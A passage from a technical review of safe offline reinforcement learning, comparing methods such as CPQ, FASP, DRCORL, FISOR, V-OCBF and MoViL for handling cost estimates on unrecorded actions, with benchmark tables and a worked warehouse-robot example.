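| CarGoal2 (5) | 5.36, 8.74 | 5.65, 7.54 | 5.28, 8.65 | 5.05, 8.84 |
| CarButton1 (5) | 9.50, 6.20 | 5.96, 5.12 | 5.57, 5.48 | 6.02, 6.38 |
| CarButton2 (5) | 10.30, 7.51 | 4.04, 2.48 | 6.49, 6.45 | 6.32, 7.69 |
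| FetchReach (5) | 8.19, −4.36 | 3.18, 1.98 | 3.91, −1.53 | 3.20, 3.92 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 21.82, 5.71 | 0.32, 3.19 | 2.71, 4.13 | 0.20, 3.76 |

The 40% refers to CarButton1, where a simulated car has to press the right button and avoid hazards. The cost was 6.02, which is 37% lower than the 9.50 of an agent with no safety mechanism. The 2026 version states this baseline explicitly. By the same measure, the conservative critic reduced the cost by 41%.

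The uncertain critic had 3% to 7% lower cost than the conservative critic on three of the four car tasks and 8% higher cost on CarButton1. These differences are small compared with the spread between runs, which was 2 to 3 cost units on the button tasks. Cost was 18% lower on FetchReach, where a robot arm moves to a target, and 93% lower on HalfCheetah, a running robot, but reward also fell on HalfCheetah. The standard critic had by far the lowest cost on CarButton2. The uncertain critic had a clearer advantage in reward, which was higher than the conservative critic's on four tasks. Its average training cost still exceeded the limit on four of the six tasks.

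The 83% comes from CarGoal2 alone, where the squared error of the gradient fell from 0.58 with the standard critic to 0.10 with the uncertain one. The conservative critic's error was 1.95, which supports the claim that it distorts slopes. But the error appears to be measured across positions in the arena, whereas the actor follows slopes across actions. A second measure, the error in the contrast between hazardous and safe areas, was lowest for the conservative critic, at 0.04 against 0.08 for the uncertain one. Bethell and colleagues attribute this to uniform inflation, but raising every estimate by the same amount wouldn't change the contrast.

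In tests of the finished policies, the most overcautious of the three came from the standard critic, which does not deliberately overestimate, so it is harder to blame overestimation for overcaution. Over ten runs, this policy had no cost on either button task, but it completed CarButton1 in only half the runs and CarButton2 in none. The conservative critic's policy succeeded in 70% of runs on CarButton1 and 80% on CarButton2, and the uncertain critic's policy succeeded in every run on both.

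The uncertain critic's policy had average costs of 20.3, 15.9 and 13.6 on CarGoal2 and the two button tasks, apparently far above the limit of 5. But the averages and the limit may be in different units. An appendix sets the cost of touching a hazard at 0.2, yet every average for the car tasks is a multiple of 0.1, which is what we would see if the tests counted each contact as 1 and averaged over ten runs. At 0.2 per contact, the three costs would be 4.1, 3.2 and 2.7, all within the limit. It is unclear from the paper which unit applies.

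The uncertainty estimates also take time to compute. A training run with the uncertain critic took 12 hours on CarGoal1 and 20 hours on each of the other car tasks, compared with 6 to 12 hours for the other methods.

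## Why do estimates fail for actions missing from the data?

An agent that keeps practising can correct an underestimated cost, though sometimes only by causing an accident. It takes an action that its critic wrongly rates as safe, the environment returns a high cost, and later updates raise the prediction. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent can't make this correction because it must learn a policy from a fixed set of recorded steps, without trying any actions itself. Each step contains a state, an action, a reward, a cost and the next state. Engineers use this method when trial and error would be dangerous or expensive, as with cars or industrial plants. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that training can draw a policy towards actions outside the data whose estimated values are wrong, and that no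 new data arrive to correct those values.

### Three steering angles, two of them recorded

Suppose a pallet partly blocks a warehouse aisle. The robots that collected the data steered by 0° or 10° and scraped the pallet at both angles. No robot tried 20°, which would clear the pallet but drive the robot into the opposite shelves. Only this step incurs a cost, all three angles earn the same reward, and the cost limit is 10.

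| Steering angle | In the data? | True cost | Critic's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | yes | 9 | 9 |
| 10° | yes | 5 | 5 |
| 20° | no | 30 | 1 |

The critic is a network that returns a number for every angle, but the data pin down only two of those numbers. The recorded cost fell by 4 when the angle rose by 10°, so a network that continues the trend in a straight line predicts 1 for 20°. With $\gamma=0.9$ and one-step updates, the error then spreads as follows:

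1. The actor looks for the lowest predicted cost at the pallet and chooses 20°.
2. One step before the pallet, the data contain a harmless move forward. Its target is a cost of 0 plus $\gamma$ times the prediction for the policy's next action, or $0.9\cdot 1=0.9$.
3. The move before that gets a target of 0.81, and the same thing happens all the way back along the aisle.

Two steps before the pallet, the policy's estimated cost is 0.81, but its true cost is 24.3. A policy that steers by 10° would have a true cost of 4.05. More training doesn't correct the estimate, because every prediction for a recorded action already equals its target and the training error is therefore zero.

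If the critic had predicted 40 for 20° instead, the policy would not have chosen that angle and the error would not have spread. Only underestimates get chosen and copied into other estimates. The same selection makes ordinary cost critics underestimate, but for actions missing from the data the errors can be much larger, and more training on the same data does not reduce them.

### What a longer target changes

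Every action in a recorded sequence is in the data, so a multi-step target needs the critic's estimate for the policy's own action only once, at the end. Ten-step targets therefore rely on these estimates about a tenth as often as one-step targets do.

In the aisle, the target depends on where the stretch of recorded steps ends. Starting two steps before the pallet, a two-step target stops at the pallet, uses the prediction for 20° and still gives 0.81. A three-step target goes past the pallet and includes the recorded cost of 9 or 5. If both angles were equally common, it would average $0.81\cdot 7=5.67$. This removes the copied error, but 5.67 is the cost of the behaviour policy, whereas the current policy would steer into the shelves at a cost of 24.3.

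Correcting for the change of policy brings the error back. Retrace scales later temporal-difference errors by the current policy's probability of the recorded action, which is now zero for both 0° and 10°. The target therefore stops at the pallet, uses the prediction for 20° and returns to 0.81.

Longer targets limit how far a wrong prediction spreads, but they don't change the choice at the pallet itself. The data contain no target of any kind for 20°, so its prediction can stay at 1 even with Monte Carlo targets, and the actor still chooses it.

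### Unknown states, changed machines and faulty sensors

An unknown action in a known state causes problems during training because the targets use the critic's estimate for that action. Unknown states don't enter the targets, which use only next states recorded in the data, so Xu and colleagues set them aside. They become a problem once the robot starts to act. A policy that steers slightly differently from the recorded robots may end up in a part of the warehouse that the data never covered, where both the critic's estimates and the actor's choices are guesses.

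A robot can also fail when the state and action are both familiar. If its brakes have worn since the data were recorded, the data still include braking at the same distance, but the outcome is now different. If its position sensor drifts, the program receives a familiar state while the robot is somewhere else. A test for unusual actions would flag neither case, so the methods below don't protect against them.

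### How the DSRL benchmark scores a policy

Most recent work on this problem reports results on DSRL (datasets for safe reinforcement learning). *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced this collection, built from more than 75,000 recorded runs of 38 tasks in three simulators. Safety-Gymnasium supplies 21 of the tasks, including the button and goal tasks and tasks that limit a robot's speed. Bullet-Safety-Gym supplies 8 with shorter episodes, and the driving simulator MetaDrive supplies 9. To get varied data, the researchers trained several safe learning algorithms under rising and falling cost limits, then removed some of the runs that had nearly the same reward and cost.

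The benchmark rescales both results:

$$\text{reward score}=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}},\qquad \text{cost score}=\frac{C}{\text{cost limit}}.$$

Here $R$ and $C$ are the undiscounted total reward and cost of an episode, and $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest recorded rewards for the task. A reward score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. A policy counts as safe if its cost score is at most 1.

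Liu and colleagues averaged each score over cost limits of 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two simulators. A policy with a cost of 30 under all three Safety-Gymnasium limits would score 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The average is 0.875, so the policy would count as safe despite breaking the strictest limit. Later papers often choose their own limits. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the others. On Safety-Gymnasium, a policy with a cost of 15 would score 0.44 under the original limits and 1.5 under the newer one, so scores from different papers aren't directly comparable.

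### CPQ: treat unknown actions as unsafe

Xu and colleagues published the conference version of an early answer to this problem, constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ), in 2022. CPQ lets the policy choose freely among actions covered by the data and marks the others as too costly. Xu and colleagues had first considered the more obvious approach of training a cost critic and keeping the policy close to the behaviour policy. But if half of the data come from an unsafe policy, staying close to the data means copying unsafe actions, and discarding the unsafe half also discards the high rewards in it.

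To detect unknown actions, the program first trains a conditional variational autoencoder on the recorded actions. Given the state, this network compresses an action into a few random numbers and reconstructs the action from them. Training makes those numbers resemble draws from a standard normal distribution. The program then samples several actions from the current policy and flags any whose compressed numbers lie too far from that distribution. The detector can also be wrong about unrecorded actions, because it was not trained on them.

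With $\nu$ for the distribution of flagged actions and $y$ for the one-step target, the cost critic minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(Q_C(s,a)-y)^2\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\nu}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big].$$

The second term raises the predicted cost of flagged actions. The program increases $\alpha$ until the average predicted cost of these actions exceeds 1.5 times the cost limit. In the aisle, the predicted cost of 20° would rise from 1 to about 15, and the policy would return to the recorded angles.

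CPQ uses the cost critic as a filter. It assigns a value of zero to any action whose predicted cost is above the limit, both when comparing actions for the actor and when computing the reward critic's targets. Zero is pessimistic only if rewards can't be negative, which the paper assumes. If every action the actor samples is over the limit, they all score zero and the actor has no basis for choosing between them. SQRL's filter handles that case by taking the least risky action.

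The theory shows what the penalty does to the rest of the critic. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero, for a table with one entry per state and action, gives the fixed point

$$\hat Q_C(s,a)=Q_C(s,a)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\frac{\nu(a_t|s_t)}{b(a_t|s_t)}\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big],$$

where $b$ is the behaviour policy. A known action gets no penalty of its own but inherits the penalties on whatever the policy does afterwards. If one later step in ten carries a penalty of 0.5, then at $\gamma=0.99$ the estimate for the known action rises by about 5. With a limit of 10, an action that really costs 7 now fails the filter. The paper says elsewhere that a suitable $\alpha$ leaves known actions unchanged, which this formula contradicts unless the policy never takes a flagged action later on.

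The proof that flagged actions end up over the limit assumes that a matrix is non-negative, but the matrix has negative entries. The conclusion still holds because the first term of the sum is enough. If flagged actions satisfy $b/\nu\le\epsilon$, any $\alpha$ of at least $2\epsilon(d-Q_C)$ raises them to the limit $d$. But the formula divides by $b$, so it covers actions that are rare in the data, not actions that are missing from it. For a missing action like 20°, where $b=0$, the squared error does not affect the prediction, and only the control on $\alpha$ stops the prediction from rising indefinitely.

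In the original CPQ experiments, three simulated robots had to move fast while keeping the torque on their joints low. Half of each dataset came from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. CPQ earned more reward than methods that stayed close to the data, and it stayed within the limit. It did much worse when Liu and colleagues ran their own implementation on all 38 DSRL tasks. Each cell gives the reward score, then the cost score.

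| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ | 0.27, 2.79 | 0.33, 1.12 | −0.06, 0.06 |
| Imitating all recorded runs | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 |
| Imitating only safe runs | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
| Constrained decision transformer | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |

(The constrained decision transformer predicts the next action from past steps and from a desired reward and cost.) A policy trained only to imitate the safe runs, without a critic, earned a higher average reward than CPQ in every simulator and kept its average cost within the limit. CPQ's costs ranged from almost zero in MetaDrive, where the car also earned no reward, to 12.5 times the limit on one of the button tasks.

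Liu and colleagues attribute these swings to cost estimates that are too low in some cases and too high in others. Their explanation fits the mechanism, but they don't report a comparison of predicted and actual costs. The MetaDrive result could also come from the filter rejecting every action and leaving the actor without guidance.

Episode length may also contribute. With a simulated car on a circular track, CPQ kept the cost to a third of the limit in Bullet-Safety-Gym, but incurred more than twice the limit in two nearly identical tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, which has longer episodes and shorter steps. More steps give one-step updates more chances to copy an error. However, policies that imitated safe runs also exceeded the limit in both of the longer tasks, so a faulty critic can't fully explain the failures.

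### FASP: invent dangerous examples and penalise them

Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, generate examples of unsafe and unknown behaviour before training the policy. Their method, FASP, first gives each recorded step a score, the highest discounted cost over the next stretch of the recorded run:

$$F(s_t,a_t)=\max_{0\le k<H}\gamma^k c_{t+k}.$$

With the paper's discount of 0.95 and a cost of 1 per violation, a score above 0.5 means that a violation follows within 13 steps. A classifier learns to recognise steps with such scores. The score depends entirely on what the robot's behaviour policy did next in the recorded data, so a harmless action is labelled unsafe if the policy acted unsafely afterwards.

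FASP also trains a conditional variational autoencoder, but this one generates whole state-action pairs to match a given score and a given remaining cost. The program sends the pairs that the classifier calls dangerous to an "unsafe" set. To find unknown pairs, it asks for scores and costs just outside the range in the data, then passes the resulting pairs through the autoencoder again. Pairs that come back badly distorted, with an error above roughly the 95th percentile of the training errors, go to an "unknown" set. If $G$ is the union of both sets, the cost critic solves

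$$\min_{Q_C}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_C(s,a)-y)^2\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim G}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]\ge\epsilon_C.$$

A multiplier enforces the constraint, so the loss has the same form as CPQ's. The reward critic has the opposite constraint, a ceiling on the predicted reward of the same pairs. The ceiling is meant to be low enough that an unsafe action has a lower value than a safe one, even if the agent receives the maximum reward until the violation. With rewards between 0 and 1, a violation 14 steps away and $\gamma=0.99$, the formula gives −0.15 per step.

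CPQ checks the actions that the current policy chooses, which are the ones most likely to have misleadingly low predictions, whereas FASP penalises the pairs that its generator produces. Nothing directs the generator towards a 20° turn at the pallet, so protection there depends on the network generalising from other generated pairs. The constraint also covers only the average over $G$. If the floor is 10, predictions of 1 and 19 satisfy it, but the actor can still exploit the prediction of 1.

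Tao and colleagues tested FASP on nine DSRL tasks, and it stayed well within the cost limit on all of them. Its average reward score was 0.72 and its average cost score was 0.08, compared with 0.16 and 2.70 for CPQ. Some of the comparison figures evidently come from the benchmark paper by Liu and colleagues, since CPQ's scores on five of the nine tasks are identical in both papers. Liu and colleagues averaged over three cost limits, but Tao and colleagues don't state the limits for their own runs, so part of the difference between FASP and CPQ may come from the scoring.

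### DRCORL: stay close to the data and add a margin

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, deal with unknown actions mainly through the actor. Their method, DRCORL (diffusion-regularised constrained offline reinforcement learning), first trains a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to imitate the recorded actions. The imitation, $\mu$, then restrains a simpler and faster policy. When the aim is reward, the policy maximises

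$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_R(s,a)\big]-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence grows large when the policy favours actions to which the imitation model $\mu$ assigns low probability, so the method doesn't need to flag unknown actions separately. Suppose $\mu$ assigns 20° a thousandth of the probability of 10°. At $\beta=0.02$, one of the tested settings, a policy that favours 20° then receives an extra penalty of $\ln(1000)/0.02\approx 345$, while the misleading gain from the critic is only 4.

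The same term also discourages actions that are recorded but rare. If 99% of the recorded robots steered by 0° and 1% by 10°, switching to the better angle would increase the penalty by $\ln(99)/0.02\approx 230$ for a gain of 4, so the robot would keep steering by 0° and scraping the pallet harder. Xu and colleagues designed CPQ to avoid this trade-off. A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty, and in the published comparison, a schedule that raised $\beta$ with the square root of training time earned the most reward.

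One of the cost critic's two further safeguards is a pretraining loss that subtracts $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]$ from the squared error. This raises the predicted cost of every action the policy takes, whether or not the action is in the data. Even if the policy equals the behaviour policy, the penalty adds $\alpha/2$ at every step in the tabular case, or $50\alpha$ in total at $\gamma=0.99$. Xu and colleagues had rejected this form of penalty because it makes the estimates for actions in the data less accurate.

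The other safeguard is an upper confidence bound like the one in CAL, here the mean of four cost critics' estimates plus two standard deviations. If the bound is well below the limit, the next update improves reward, and if it is well above, the update reduces cost. Near the limit, the program combines the two update directions and removes the part of each that works against the other.

The bound protects against actions missing from the data only if the critics disagree about them. If four critics all extend the straight line in the aisle example, they might predict 0, 1, 1 and 2 for 20°. The bound would then be 2.4, which is still the lowest cost of any action.

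Guo and colleagues also bound the true cost of the learned policy. If $\epsilon$ limits its divergence from the behaviour policy in both directions, $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a step and $A$ is the largest average cost advantage of the behaviour policy's actions, then

$$J_C(\pi)\ \le\ J_C(b)+\frac{(c_{\max}+\gamma A)\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

They interpret this as a guarantee that a policy close to the data is at least as safe as the data. At $\gamma=0.99$, with $c_{\max}=1$, $A=0$ and a small divergence of 0.01, the added term is 1,414, while the discounted cost cannot exceed 100. The bound is informative only if the divergence is below 0.00005. Also, a policy that matches the behaviour policy is unsafe if the behaviour policy was unsafe.

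The experiments cover four DSRL tasks, in which simulated robots run under a speed limit. The table lists their results alongside those from the other two papers.

| Task | DRCORL | FASP | CPQ, run by Liu and colleagues | Imitating safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.88, 0.89 | 0.83, 0.00 | −1.01, 0.00 | 0.98, 0.29 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.86, 0.00 | 0.98, 0.17 | 0.29, 0.74 | 0.88, 0.54 |
| Hopper | 0.68, 0.79 | 0.81, 0.20 | 0.14, 2.11 | 0.36, 0.67 |
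| Walker2d | 0.74, 0.30 | not tested | 0.04, 0.21 | 0.79, 0.04 |

DRCORL was the only method in its paper to stay within the limit on all four tasks. That limit was 10, stricter than the limits used for the last two columns. Even so, imitating safe runs comes close to DRCORL or beats it on three of the four robots, so these tasks are a weak test of how well a method handles unknown actions. The paper's own imitation baseline broke the limit on all four tasks.

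CPQ's cost scores on Hopper vary so much between papers that a single reported score is weak evidence. The score was 2.11 in the benchmark paper, 0.00 in Guo and colleagues' paper and 15.31 in Tao and colleagues'. Guo and colleagues used the strictest limit, 10, which should have made their score worse. Differences in implementation or random seeds must account for much of the spread.

A recent method of this kind, from *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), adds a penalty based on learned reward and cost values to a model that predicts actions from past steps. The paper reports better results than strong baselines across all 38 tasks.

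### Does the penalty spoil the values of known actions?

The main objection to marking unknown actions as dangerous is that raising a network's prediction for one action also changes its predictions for others. Suppose the penalty raises the prediction for 20° to 15, and the network draws a straight line from there to 10°, which has a cost of 5. The prediction for 12° rises from 4.2 to 7, and the prediction for every angle above 15° exceeds the limit of 10, regardless of its true cost. The penalty keeps the robot out of the shelves, but it also rules out angles that may have been better than either recorded one.

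Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their cost critic is "distorted" and that the inflated values spread to actions near the edge of the data. The critic didn't work well when they used it as an ordinary penalty with a multiplier, so CPQ only checks whether its prediction is above or below the limit. In their experiments, CPQ's cost was sometimes lower than necessary, which they attribute to the detector flagging known actions by mistake. A better detector would fix that error, but not the spread through the network or the penalties that known actions inherit from later steps.

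Research on reward indirectly supports the objection. *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that penalties on value estimates introduce unnecessary bias, and that applying them only where errors are likely reduces it and improves performance. But reward penalties lower estimates, and rewards have no fixed limit to cross, so the size of the effect may not carry over to costs.

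FASP's ablation of its danger threshold comes closest to a test for costs. Lowering the threshold labels more of the data as unsafe, because violations further in the future then count.

| Threshold | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps ahead, approximately | 1 | 6 | 14 | 23 | 45 |
| CarCircle | 1.03, 2.40 | 1.00, 0.89 | 0.67, 0.02 | 0.62, 0.00 | 0.53, 0.00 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.97, 4.50 | 0.83, 1.13 | 0.86, 0.46 | 0.31, 0.13 | 0.29, 0.03 |
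| AntVelocity | 1.21, 2.66 | 0.89, 1.22 | 0.83, 0.07 | 0.41, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |

(The paper lists 32 steps for the threshold of 0.10, but $0.95^{32}$ is 0.19.) On PointGoal2, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 cut the reward score from 0.86 to 0.31, although the policy's cost was already less than half the limit. On AntVelocity, the strictest setting left no reward. Marking too much as dangerous can shrink the usable set until the task becomes impossible.

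But the experiment varies the label for dangerous behaviour, not the penalty on unknown actions. Tao and colleagues list the importance of the unknown-action component among their research questions, but to answer it they train each method on smaller fractions of the data. With a quarter of the data, FASP still stayed within the limit on three MetaDrive tasks, while imitation of safe runs no longer did. That shows the whole method is robust to having less data, but not whether the penalty on unknown pairs is the cause. DRCORL's ablations cover only the cost limit and the schedule for $\beta$, so they don't separate the effects of the pessimistic loss, the ensemble margin and the pull towards the data.

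Varying CPQ's threshold for flagging an action would settle the question. At each threshold, an experiment would compare the predicted cost of held-out recorded actions with their true cost under the policy, and measure the share of safe actions that the filter blocks. A simulator can supply the true costs and show which actions are safe.

Even with a perfect detector, fixed data can't show whether an unrecorded action is harmless or disastrous. In the aisle, ruling out 20° does no harm, since 10° is available and within the limit. If the limit were 4, both recorded angles would break it, and the policy could comply only by risking an angle that no robot had tried. How much the penalty harms the policy therefore depends on whether the data already contain a good and safe action for each state. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *LexiSafe* that estimation errors can make offline policies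 either infeasible or too cautious, and they train their critics only on recorded actions.

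## Can a safety estimate be learned from recorded actions alone?

The critic in the aisle example went wrong because its targets used a prediction for a 20° turn that no robot had tried. Penalties on unknown actions raise such predictions after the critic has made them. Other methods build their targets without these predictions.

The simplest way is to update the estimate using the next recorded action instead of the action the policy would choose. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) starts from this update. It needs no values for unseen actions, but it learns the value of the behaviour policy. If the robots steered by 0° (cost 9) and 10° (cost 5) equally often, the state at the pallet gets a value of 7, although a policy that always steered by 10° would have a cost of 5.

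Taking the lowest recorded cost in each state would fix this if the data contained several actions per state. But when states are continuous, a robot hardly ever visits exactly the same state twice, so the data usually contains only one action for each state. The network has to infer the best action from similar states.

### An average that leans towards the best action

An ordinary average is the number with the smallest total squared distance to the data. *Expectile regression* keeps the squares but weights the two sides differently. For cost, where lower is better, the state value $V$ minimises

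$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[w\,(Q_C(s,a)-V(s))^2\big],\qquad w=\begin{cases}\tau & \text{if } Q_C(s,a)<V(s),\\ 1-\tau & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $\tau$ between 0.5 and 1. Recorded actions that are cheaper than the current value pull harder on it than expensive ones do. In the aisle, the two pulls balance when $\tau(V-5)=(1-\tau)(9-V)$, which gives $V=9-4\tau$.

| τ | Value if both angles are equally common | Value if 1% of robots steered by 10° |
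|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.00 | 8.96 |
| 0.7 | 6.20 | 8.91 |
| 0.9 | 5.40 | 8.67 |
| 0.99 | 5.04 | 7.00 |

This calculation doesn't use the misleading prediction of 1 for a 20° turn. The one-step target then becomes $c+\gamma V(s')$, which uses the value of the next state instead of the predicted value of the policy's next action. At $\tau=0.9$, the estimate two steps before the pallet is $0.81\cdot5.4=4.37$. The true cost of steering by 10° from there is 4.05, and the earlier critic had predicted 0.81.

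The weakness, shown in the last column, is that a good action few robots took barely changes the value unless $\tau$ is very close to 1. The example code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses $\tau = 0.7$, at which the better angle would hardly change the value.

Implicit Q-learning also learns a separate value for each recorded action, and a policy that imitates recorded actions with more weight on the better ones.

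### FISOR: the safest recorded action

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, applied expectile regression to the worst-moment safety value. Their method, FISOR (feasibility-guided safe offline reinforcement learning), aims for zero violations. To their knowledge, every earlier safe offline method had limited only the average cost.

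A cost limit of zero forbids all violations, but it makes the safety estimate sensitive to small errors. Total cost is never negative, so a perfectly safe state has a value of exactly 0, and the smallest overestimate makes it look unsafe. The worst-moment value is below zero in safe states, so an estimate can be slightly too high or too low and still identify the state as safe.

FISOR trains the action value $Q$ with the discounted update of 2019, but replaces that update's minimum over all actions with $V(s')$. It trains $V$ on $Q$ with the uneven loss above, so $V$ approximates the danger of the safest recorded action. FISOR treats a state with $V(s)\le0$ as one from which the agent can stay safe.

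The policy is trained to maximise reward among the actions with $Q(s,a)\le0$ in states where safety is possible, and to reduce the danger, regardless of reward, in all others. Zheng and colleagues show that the best such policy has the form $\pi(a|s)\propto b(a|s)\,w(s,a)$, where $b$ is the behaviour policy and $w$ is a weight computed from the values. They train a diffusion model to sample actions from this distribution. The safety values don't depend on the policy, so the program can learn them before training the policy. Yu and colleagues instead train the critic, the policy and the multiplier together, and Zheng and colleagues attribute severe instability to this joint training.

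An action that the behaviour policy never takes has $b(a|s)=0$, so the formula rules it out whatever its weight. But a trained diffusion model only approximates the formula and can produce an action missing from the recorded data. The safety critic was trained without data on such an action, so using it to check the action would give little protection.

Zheng and colleagues report that FISOR was the only method in their DSRL comparison to meet the safety requirement on every task, and that it had the highest return on most of them. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a later comparison on 17 tasks, in which FISOR exceeded the limit on one. On that task, a simulated drive through dense traffic, it incurred 1.26 times the allowed cost.

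### When the best recorded action was lucky

The loss favours good outcomes, even when they happen by chance. Suppose a robot brakes at the same icy spot in ten runs, and braking is the only recorded action. It stops safely once, with a worst-moment value of −1, and slides over the line nine times, with a value of +1.

If the program applies the uneven loss directly to these outcomes, the state's value is 0 at $\tau=0.9$ and −0.83 at $\tau=0.99$. The second value makes the state look comfortably safe, although nine runs in ten fail. A separate action value prevents this by first averaging the ten outcomes to 0.8. Since there is no better action to favour, the state's value is also 0.8 at any $\tau$.

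That protection depends on the action value averaging over outcomes. If every recorded action differs slightly, a flexible network can fit each outcome separately and memorise the lucky one. Even a correct average can be negative, and therefore count as safe, although some runs fail.

### V-OCBF: expectiles without an action value

*V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) learns a control barrier function from recorded runs. Its uneven loss compares $V(s)$ directly with targets computed from the recorded next state. These targets use the same discounted expression as FISOR, once the sign is reversed to match the convention here. Because there is no $Q$ in between, the loss can't separate a good choice from a lucky result.

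Tayal and colleagues recognised the danger of following lucky transitions and tested several values of $\tau$ on simulated robots with a speed limit. Each cell gives the reward, then the cost.

| Robot | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 565, 0 | 640, 0 | 792, 0 | 735, 0.02 |
| HalfCheetah | 100, 0 | 181, 0 | 680, 0 | 583, 0.05 |
| Hopper | 97, 0 | 127, 0 | 770, 0 | 527, 0.27 |

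Raising $\tau$ as far as 0.9 increased reward without incurring safety costs. Hopper earned eight times as much reward at 0.9 as at 0.5, where the value describes the average recorded behaviour and so rules out much that a better policy could do safely. At 0.99, all three robots incurred safety costs, which Tayal and colleagues attribute to chance in the data. Reward also fell, although it should have risen if the filter had only become more permissive. The values had probably become too high in some places and too low in others, for instance because they followed a few badly fitted samples.

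On a simulated car with predictable motion, however, the share of safe episodes rose steadily from 96.5% at $\tau=0.5$ to 98.3% at $\tau=0.99$. There were no lucky transitions to distort the critic's estimates, so raising $\tau$ to favor the best outcome more strongly did no harm.

### An unrecorded action returns at deployment

V-OCBF keeps unrecorded actions out of training, but its deployed filter can output them. At every step, a policy that imitates the data proposes an action, and the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest action that satisfies the barrier condition. In the published settings, the danger value may rise per unit of time by no more than its current distance below zero. At a value of −0.2, for example, the maximum rate is 0.2.

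The filter predicts how each action changes the danger using a model of the system, which it also learns from the data. In every state, the model represents the effect of an action as a straight line. At the pallet, it would extend the trend from 0° and 10° to 20°, as the faulty critic did. The filter stays close to the proposed action, which limits how far it moves along that line, but the only hard bounds on its search are the machine's physical limits. If no action satisfies the condition, the filter allows a violation, with a heavy penalty in the optimisation.

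Tayal and colleagues measured how the learned model of the car's motion affected safety. The car was safe in 99.5% of episodes with the true equations of motion, 98.3% with the learned model, and 96.3% with a model trained for a quarter as long. When they also used the learned model to train the barrier, the share fell to 94.6%, which supports their decision not to train the barrier with it.

These figures provide little evidence of how the filter handles actions missing from the data. The car's steering commands were drawn uniformly from the whole permitted range, so the data included every kind of turn. A proper test would use recordings of drivers who never turned sharply.

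In the same experiment, imitation alone was safe in 48.9% of episodes and FISOR in 95.8%. When steering a boat through a current, V-OCBF was safe in 97.6% of episodes and FISOR in 85.8%. V-OCBF had a filter correcting every action and FISOR didn't, so V-OCBF's lead doesn't necessarily mean its safety values were better.

### MoViL: one more safe step per layer

FISOR and V-OCBF use expectiles to keep unrecorded actions out of the targets, but they still rely on a discount, which makes failures far in the future hard to detect. Wang and Zhang's monotone viability learning (MoViL) replaces the safety value with a series of yes-or-no questions.

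Layer 0, written $K_0$, contains every state without a present violation. Each further layer keeps the states from which some action leads safely into the layer before:

$$K_{k+1}=\{s\in K_k:\ \text{some action leads from } s \text{ into } K_k \text{ with certainty}\}.$$

A state in $K_k$ therefore has some way to stay safe for the next $k$ steps. The layers can only shrink as $k$ grows, and under mild continuity conditions they converge to the viable set.

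In the corridor where failure at the end is certain, layer 0 removes the failure cell, layer 1 removes the cell before it, and layer 20 removes the cell 20 steps from the failure. Unlike a discounted critic, MoViL rules out that cell as definitely as it rules out the last cell before the failure.

Each label needs only one recorded step and the finished estimate for the state that step reached. How far ahead the estimate extends depends on the number of layers, not on a long recording or a randomly drawn horizon. This is dynamic programming over many steps, similar to Feng and colleagues' training in blocks of time.

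Information still travels back only one step per layer. In the benchmark tests, Wang and Zhang trained between 20 and 100 layers, and stopped once the share of held-out states that passed had nearly stopped changing, with a tolerance of 0.5% over eight layers. That rule could miss a long but rarely visited corridor. If the corridor's 100 cells make up 1% of the held-out states, each layer removes only 0.01% of the held-out states. Eight layers would remove 0.08%, which is within the tolerance, so training could end long before the removals reached the entrance.

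### Which states each layer keeps

The definition requires a state to have one safe action, but a program with fixed data can look for that action only among those recorded. MoViL trains a network to estimate, for each state, the share of recorded behaviour that leads into the previous layer without a violation. It keeps the state if the estimate is at least $p_{\min}=0.1$.

The network learns with an uneven loss at $\tau=0.995$, so that rare safe steps count heavily. For yes-or-no labels, the loss has the same minimum as expectile regression. If a share $p$ of the labels is "yes", the ideal output is

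$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p+(1-\tau)(1-p)}.$$

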